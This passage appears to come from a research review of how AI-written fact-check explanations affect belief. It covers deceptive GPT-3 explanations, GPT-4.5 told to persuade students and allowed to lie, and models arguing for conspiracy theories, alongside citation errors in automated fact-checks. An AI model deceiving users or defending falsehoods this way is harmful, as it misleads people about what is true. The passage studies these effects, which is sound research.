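The researchers measured discernment, which is the percentage of true headlines that people believe minus the percentage of false ones they believe. Compared with no fact-check, human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them, a difference that could be due to chance.

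Two effects are clearer when the results are split by ChatGPT's verdict instead of averaged. People who had to see its fact-checks were 12.75 points less likely to believe the true headlines that it called false, and 9.12 points more likely to believe the false headlines that it was unsure about. Its correct judgements did not significantly change what people believed. People may have already rejected many of the headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false, leaving less room for improvement.

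The second effect points to a risk for systems that explain their uncertainty. "It is possible" may accurately describe what a model knows, but a reader could take it as weak support for the headline. However, this result comes from only two headlines, and the result for mislabelled true headlines comes from four. Current systems can also search for recent news, so they will probably answer "unsure" less often than GPT-3.5 did.

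When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, they opened them for slightly more than half of the headlines. For false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly identified as false, belief was 29 points higher among those who opened the fact-check than among those who did not. People may have opened the fact-checks for headlines they already found plausible, so this difference doesn't show that the fact-checks increased belief.

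### Is it the label or the argument?

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) included the comparison missing from the experiments above. In the experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw feedback from an AI system and could change their rating. One group saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the other also saw a reason. The feedback was wrong about half the time.

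The researchers used GPT-3 to write the reasons. They gave it examples from LIAR-PLUS and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because..." for each headline. They then chose explanations that were relevant to the headline and not repetitive. Their "deceptive" explanations were therefore a selection of the better attempts to defend a wrong label. These are the estimated effects on the five-point scale:

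| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made wrong labels significantly more persuasive, which is direct evidence that an explanation can add to the harm a wrong label does. However, the labels alone account for about 70% of the total effect in both columns. The estimates come from a statistical model with interacting effects, so their directions are more reliable than their exact sizes.

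Danry and colleagues also found that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this may be because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people already lean towards the right answer, so an honest explanation has less room to change their ratings.

The quality of the reasoning mattered for false headlines. One of these was that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on 2 April. GPT-3's explanation for why it was true described a nationwide bus tour for a different campaign. Even if the tour were real, it would not show that the organisation had announced the event. Belief in a false headline was 0.35 points lower when the explanation had a gap of this kind than when its conclusion followed from its reasons. That difference is about as large as the average effect of adding an explanation.

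Other kinds of protection did not work as well. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by wrong feedback. People who said they knew more about the topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a wrong explanation.

An earlier version of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) also describes about 600 people who rated trivia statements. One of its printed examples has the wrong answer. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This mistake does not affect the results above, which concern only news headlines.

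### Arguments from a system that is usually right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a larger difference between giving a wrong answer alone and giving an argument for it. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly, and the AI adviser always supported the wrong answer. The students' confidence in their original answers to these questions averaged 95%.

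Some students saw a single line stating the adviser's answer. Others could discuss the question for up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, which was told to be as persuasive as possible and was allowed to lie. The single line persuaded 17% of students to switch to the wrong answer, and the conversation persuaded 42%. A written summary cannot respond to a reader's objections, so it would probably have a smaller effect than a conversation. In Palod and colleagues' smaller experiment, adding a written argument raised acceptance of wrong answers only from 54% to 58%.

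Jones and colleagues also varied the adviser's record on the first four questions and whether students learned the correct answers along the way. These are the percentages who accepted the wrong answer on the fifth question:

| | Right four times | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, students learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no answers given | 38% | 48% |
| Single line, students learned the answers | 25% | 6% |
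| Single line, no answers given | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answers could tell a good adviser from a bad one, but this made them more vulnerable when a good adviser made a mistake. The break-even calculations for ED2D assume that people react to a wrong explanation the same way however accurate the system is. The top row suggests that they don't, and that a reliable system's rare mistakes may do more damage than those calculations imply.

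Students who did not learn the answers showed no significant difference in trust between the two kinds of adviser. Readers of fact-checks may be more like these students, since they rarely find out later whether a verdict was right.

The experiments also give some reason to value arguments. In the third experiment, students had no feedback on the first four questions. When the adviser disagreed with them on those questions, conversations persuaded 81% of students if the adviser was right and 48% if it was wrong. The single line persuaded 25% and 32%, respectively. So the arguments corrected many more students but also misled some others. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the students who received right and wrong advice were different people.

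Students were confident about those questions, so they probably knew something they could use to test the argument. In the first experiment, students were very unsure about the fifth question, and the adviser was no more persuasive when it was right (76%) than when it was wrong (82%). People often turn to a fact-checker because they know little about a claim, which is also when they are least able to recognise a bad argument.

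### When a model has to defend a falsehood

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI model instructed to argue for or against the theory. A check classified 91% of the theories as false.

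| Model | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change in belief after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, with instructions to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, arguments for and against the theory shifted belief by similar amounts unless the model had to be truthful. However, large shifts towards the truth were more common. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the view being argued, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. People in that study also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative, so favourable ratings don't indicate that an explanation is right.

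In the truthful version, GPT-4o refused to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it. When it did try to promote the theory, it was less persuasive than before. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last study, argued against the theory in most conversations where it was told to promote it, even without an instruction to be truthful, and belief fell by an average of 14 points.

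This matters for systems that choose a verdict first and then tell a language model to justify it. If the verdict is wrong, the model has much the same task as the models in this study. Telling the model to be truthful and letting it disagree with the verdict could prevent some misleading summaries, but not all, since truthful arguments for the theories still raised belief by an average of 4.6 points.

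Corrections worked much better here than Snopes' text did when shown beside ED2D's. In the first study, after the AI had promoted a theory in conversation, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false statements. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This was probably because participants knew which source was wrong and heard an answer to each false point, while people who saw both ED2D and Snopes had to work this out for themselves. The researchers measured belief straight after the correction, and a publisher may not find a mistake until days after people have read it.

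### Do readers get better at judging claims themselves?

An explanation could also affect how well people judge later claims without help. Han and colleagues tested this with participants who had seen claims that ED2D judged correctly. Three of the groups then judged ten new claims without explanations. Those who had read ED2D's debates were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who had seen only claims.

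This result is promising but fragile. Each group had only 25 people, the test came straight after the main task, and Han and colleagues do not report a significance test for the difference. The published figures also have problems. Snopes' readers scored 78.4% on true claims and 84.8% on false ones, which average 81.6%, but the paper gives their overall score as 78.6%. Three other percentages do not correspond to any whole number of correct answers from 25 people judging five claims each.

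In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four headline-and-picture pairs were real or fake. They then discussed the same pairs with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new pairs alone.

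The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 points while they were using it. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items. The first-session score was measured after people had already used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the decline as a fall from before the study started.

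People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot again, is a better test of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the study provides no clear evidence that people's skills had declined between sessions. The larger fall at the end of sessions could mean that people had come to depend on the chatbot, or that they were tired and had lost interest. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a group without AI to distinguish skill loss from reliance.

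Participants' written answers to open-ended survey questions are inconclusive. The researchers sorted participants into five types, including "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers", but they quote one participant's remark about having been "fairly passive" as an example of both types.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Han and colleagues compared different groups after a single session, while Rani and colleagues compared the same people over a month. A few good explanations might teach people what to look for, even if using a chatbot repeatedly makes them put in less effort. ED2D's readers also judged only written claims, while Rani and colleagues' participants had to recognise AI-generated pictures as well, and knowing how to check a written claim may not help with that.

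It may also matter that evidence summaries usually tell people things instead of asking them questions. Danry told MIT News that systems that "tell" encourage reliance, while systems that "ask" are better at teaching people to judge for themselves. In Rani and colleagues' study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on fake items afterwards. However, the correlation was weak (0.29), and the researchers examined many conversational strategies, so it could be a coincidence.

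Neither study shows what wrong explanations do to people's skills. Han and colleagues gave the later test only to people who had seen correct explanations, and Rani and colleagues removed the six items that their system had misjudged. The first study by Costello and colleagues hints that the effects can spread, because a conversation in which an AI promoted one conspiracy theory also increased belief in others it had not discussed.

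## How can a summary misstate its evidence and still look authoritative?

A summary can misuse its evidence even when the verdict is right. *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a photograph that supposedly showed 26 corrupt Chinese politicians shortly before their execution. AgentFact, an automated system, correctly rated the claim false. One of its two sources was a page of search results from the photo agency Getty Images, headed "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos". The other was a Human Rights Watch page about China's campaign against corruption, which did not mention the picture. The human fact-check cited Getty's original caption, which identified the people as convicted criminals at a sentencing rally in Wenzhou in 2004.

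AgentFact's explanation was plausible because it reached the right verdict and cited two well-known organisations. But it was not faithful to the evidence, since neither source establishes what the photograph shows. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but they have to check the evidence to judge faithfulness. Volunteers in Wang and colleagues' study were rating plausibility when they gave ChatGPT high marks for soundness, even though it had been given no reports.

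### Errors that a right verdict can hide

The faulty texts in this table are made up. The evidence is from PolitiFact's check of the 1969 oil-spill claim.

| Error | Faulty text | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | "A blowout in 1970 spilled 120,000 barrels." | The largest American blowout on the list, in 1969, spilled an estimated 100,000 barrels. |
| Citation that does not support its sentence | "Small spills can be devastating", with a link to the petroleum institute's report | Scientists told PolitiFact this. The report ranks blowouts by volume. |
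| Omitted contrary evidence | No mention of the Minerals Management Service | The agency described the 1969 spill as the last "significant" one. |
| Lost qualification | "The 1969 spill was the largest in American history." | It was the largest from a marine well. |
| False balance | "Experts are divided on whether volume determines harm." | All three scientists said that harm has little to do with volume. |

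PolitiFact's verdict of "False" would still be right in all five cases. Comparing each sentence with its source would expose most of these errors, but not the omission, because there is no sentence to compare. This check can also miss false balance, because every sentence may be accurate even when the summary gives one weak source as much space as several strong ones.

### How often drafts misuse their evidence

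Researchers count these errors in different ways, so their figures cannot be combined into one error rate. Some of the most detailed figures come from QRAFT, a system that Sahnan, Corney and colleagues introduced in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025). It drafts a full article from a claim, its verdict and a set of documents. One AI agent reduces the documents to bullet points and plans the article, a second writes it, and a third edits it. The editor asks ten questions about the draft and then lists changes, and the editing can repeat up to five times.

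On 1,227 test claims, 1.29% of the web addresses that QRAFT cited were not among the documents it had received. The rate was 3.51% without the editor and 2.30% for GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt. These percentages do not count supplied addresses attached to the wrong sentence, so the full rate of bad citations is probably higher.

Professional fact-checkers then rated articles on 12 claims about climate change, without knowing who or what had written them.

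| Average rating out of 5 | Expert's article | QRAFT | GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5.00 | 4.47 | 4.41 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.66 | 4.16 | 3.91 |
| Presentation of evidence | 4.79 | 3.45 | 3.62 |
| Fit to publish | 4.83 | 3.25 | 3.16 |

QRAFT's articles were almost as easy to follow as the experts' but much worse at presenting evidence. One article gave the amount of carbon dioxide released by burning fossil fuels but did not connect it to the claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. The fact-checkers also found statements presented as general facts that were true only in a particular context. The oil-spill table lost a qualification in the same way, and a count of invented web addresses would miss this kind of error.

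Prometheus-2, a language model used as a judge, rated QRAFT higher than the fact-checkers did. Across the full test set, it scored QRAFT's presentation of evidence at 4.56, well above the simple prompt's 4.11, while the fact-checkers rated QRAFT slightly below the simple prompt. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the fact-checkers rated different claims, and only 12 of them. QRAFT ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models.

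Three annotators rated 40 cases from RW-Post, a collection of social media posts that Snopes had checked. They compared AgentFact with LEMMA, an earlier system, and with explanations that GPT-4o had extracted from Snopes' articles. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Extracted from Snopes | AgentFact | LEMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
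| Proper use of evidence | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Support for the verdict | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Annotators could give partial marks, so a score of 0.77 does not mean that 23% of the explanations contained errors. But both systems scored higher on using evidence than on reasoning from it. A safeguard that only checks whether the sources are real and accurately described would therefore miss much of what the annotators marked down.

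### Chatbots that answer "is this true?"

X users often reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and the platform's chatbot, Grok, typically answers within about a minute. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026 and used another language model, Claude, to classify the answers. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. The rest gave readers nothing specific to check, since 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence.

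Claude labelled Grok's verdict "mixed" on 20% of the posts Grok answered, but the real share is probably lower because Claude used that label more often than two human coders did. Some of these mixed verdicts may be false balance. Wack and Warren asked Perplexity, an AI system that searches the web, to assess a sample of the posts that received them, and it found the central claim accurate in 100 of the 167 cases it could resolve. However, a mixed verdict is fair if a post's central claim is accurate but its details are misleading.

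Grok's verdicts may be about as reliable as a single professional fact-checker's. Wack and Warren cite an audit by Renault and colleagues in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The comparison doesn't cover the text around the verdicts. Wack and Warren recorded whether an answer had a source, but not whether the source supported the answer.

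The choice of sources is another concern. *ShareChat* (2025) analyses chatbot conversations that users had made public, in which Grok gave sources 57% of the time, with 40,624 references to X and 12,507 to Wikipedia. A post on X can be the best source for what someone said there, but it can also be another copy of the rumour. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tests how four assistants fact-check claims. Facebook was among the ten most cited sites for most of them, although fact-checking organisations also appeared often. The credibility of the sources varied slightly depending on whether the user wrote as a fact-checker or as someone who already believed the claim.

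### AI-drafted notes under posts

Community notes on X increasingly come from AI. Indicator reported in May 2026 that eight AI bots were writing half of them. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of helpful notes that X displays. People still decide which notes appear by rating them, and X's algorithm favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

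In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was necessary and wrote it. Li and Bakker compared the system's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 written by people on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, but 13.1% of the AI notes earned the "helpful" status that puts a note on display, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes came later and collected fewer ratings.

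Other comparisons disagree about whether AI or human writers do better. R Street Institute's *New R Street Study*, which covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, states in its headline that AI writers outperform humans. Columbia Journalism Review found neither obviously better and noted that quality depends heavily on who designed the bot. All of these figures are based on raters' approval. Raters may well reward accuracy, but they can also reward a note that merely looks well researched.

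### What makes a text look trustworthy

Li and Bakker offer some evidence about this, because raters on X can attach tags that explain their ratings. Favourable tags are available for notes rated helpful or somewhat helpful, and critical tags for notes rated unhelpful or somewhat helpful. These are the average percentages of eligible ratings that carried each tag, on posts with both kinds of note:

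| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Clear | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Irrelevant sources | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Raters gave the AI notes more credit than the human ones for their sources and neutral language. But raters who criticised a note were about as likely to call it incorrect, incomplete or reliant on irrelevant sources whether AI or a human wrote it. This would fit with reputable links and a calm tone making the AI notes look better than they were, though the extra credit may also have been deserved. The AI notes cited Reuters almost five times as often as the human ones, and independent ratings put their sources higher for factual reporting. The AI notes also drew proportionally fewer unhelpful ratings, so complaints about their accuracy may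 have been rarer overall.

The tags cannot show whether an irrelevant citation makes people trust a text more. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same text with relevant citations, irrelevant ones or none. It is clearer that the number of citations is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 gave a link in 97.8% of its answers to questions about the news and was right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a link in only 84.7% of its answers but was right 93.7% of the time. Across the six chatbots tested, citation rates and accuracy were not significantly related, although six is too few to rule out a relationship.

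The evidence on quotations is weaker. Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment mentioned quotations among their reasons for believing wrong explanations, but the researchers did not vary how many quotations they saw. Struß and colleagues refer to a "Numeric-Truth Effect", in which numbers give a claim a false sense of credibility, but they cite earlier research for this and report no data of their own. If the effect extends to summaries, an invented figure such as "120,000 barrels" would do more harm than a vague phrase such as "a large amount".

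Fluent prose is hard to separate from the other things a good writer does. Li and Bakker's AI notes were longer and harder to read than the human ones, at roughly a tenth-grade level rather than a seventh-grade one, but raters called both kinds clear equally often, so simple wording does not explain the AI notes' better ratings. The fact-checkers who assessed QRAFT found its articles easy to follow but still marked down the evidence, which suggests that professionals, at least, can judge evidence separately from readability when they look closely.

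### Checking each sentence against its source

The most direct safeguard is a program that compares every sentence with the source it cites. Hasan and colleagues included one in their entry for CheckThat! 2026. After a language model writes the article, the program deletes citations of pages outside the supplied evidence. It then searches for passages that support uncited factual sentences, and adds a citation if an inference model classifies the passage as entailing the sentence. It also removes redundant citations from sentences that have several.

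These steps do not remove a sentence whose only citation leads to a supplied document that does not support it. The language model can catch such errors earlier, when it criticises its own draft, but it does this only if the draft has fewer than three citations, fewer than two different sources, or a substantial factual sentence with no citation. A draft with none of these problems would skip the review, even if its citations were misapplied throughout.

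Preventing a summary from omitting evidence requires a different safeguard, such as Hasan and colleagues' instruction to report evidence that conflicts with the verdict. They tested the system on benchmark claims but not with readers.

### Showing the passage beside the sentence

Another option is to let readers check the summary against its evidence. In the Wenzhou case, readers who saw the stock-photo page's heading beside the explanation would probably notice that the heading did not identify the people in the picture.

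Si and colleagues found that showing readers ten whole passages beside an explanation did not significantly protect them from its mistakes. Showing a single passage beside each sentence of the explanation might work better, because readers would not have to search almost 1,900 words for the relevant line. Warren and colleagues did not compare different ways of displaying the documents, so their experiment cannot settle this.

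A short passage can also hide a lost qualification. For example, a source might explain that it is ranking marine wells, then call the 1969 spill the largest in the next sentence. A display that shows only the second sentence will seem to confirm the error.

### Human editing

X has tried human editing on a large scale. In February 2026 it introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions from the first three months. The final versions scored significantly higher for helpfulness than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more.

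Only 7.3% of the suggestions criticised sources, and Grok adopted 37.7% of these, a higher rate than for most other types. Almost half of all suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable statement. De and colleagues found that notes improved most clearly after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, while the gain from source criticism could be due to chance. They had only 285 revisions to analyse for this.

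Better drafts rarely led to published notes. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. The main obstacle seems to be a lack of ratings. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters, and most people who rated a first version did not return to rate the second. The posts may also have been harder, since 76.5% had attracted no other note. This test on real users measures whether they find a note helpful, not whether the note is faithful or leaves readers better informed.

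Professional editing can correct errors that ordinary raters might miss. In CO-FACTCHECKER, Sahnan and colleagues let an expert comment on a model's reasoning, and a second component changes the faulty steps before the model continues. In one example, a model took a finding about an assault weapons ban as proof of a claim about a complete gun ban. It also treated an inauthentic source as evidence, although fact-checkers had used it only to show where the claim was spreading. When the expert commented in an ordinary chat instead, the model did not act on all of the comments. People who tried both methods preferred editing the reasoning.

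Such editing takes time. The fact-checkers who assessed QRAFT said that an AI-written article needs even more scrutiny than a colleague's, and that a complete draft would not save them much work. They were more interested in guiding the system at each stage. A publisher that wants faithful summaries may therefore have to give up some of automation's speed.

### Adapting explanations to the reader

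In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to tailor an explanation to its reader without changing its facts. Their system, PERPL, receives an existing explanation, the evidence and a profile of the reader's age, education, news habits and style of thinking. It may change the order, detail and wording, but must keep the verdict, factual claims, sources and any necessary qualifications.

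To create training examples, a language model rewrites each explanation in four styles: direct, evidence-led, reasoning-led and plain. A second model checks that each version keeps the verdict's meaning, makes only factual claims that the evidence supports, and doesn't overstate what the evidence establishes. Versions that fail go back for revision, at most twice. A third model then plays readers with different profiles and chooses the version that each would prefer. A small language model learns from these choices, and later from comparisons between its own rewrites.

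Wen and colleagues tested PERPL on 271 claims with ten reader profiles each. Three language models judged fidelity by majority vote, and 95.8% of the 2,710 rewrites passed, leaving about 115 failures. Before training, the same small model passed 74.0% of the time, so the method clearly helped. But the fidelity audit takes place only during training and testing, so in use the trained model's explanations reach readers without one.

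The rewrites that simulated readers preferred were not always the most faithful. Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites passed the fidelity check only 83.2% of the time, yet the simulated readers preferred them to the originals in 83% to 86% of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 99.1%, but two of the three judges preferred its rewrites less often than PERPL's. In a separate test with one judge for each measure, the last stage of PERPL's training raised the share of preferred rewrites from 82.7% to 89.8% but lowered the fidelity pass rate from 95.4% to 93.3%.

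Shortening a summary can remove limitations of the evidence. PERPL, for example, produced two summaries for the false claim that carbon dioxide is not a problem because the Earth has more than enough plant life to absorb it. The summary for a profile that favored careful thought ran to two paragraphs and included the fact that the evidence did not quantify how much plants and oceans can absorb. The summary for a more intuitive profile was "Refuted" and a single sentence, without that limitation. The verdict on this claim does not depend on the missing detail, but the verdict on a more borderline claim might.

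Language models played all of the readers in these tests. Wen and colleagues plan to collect preferences from people, which would show whether the simulated ones are realistic. Researchers would need to measure separately whether the rewrites help people judge claims or notice errors.
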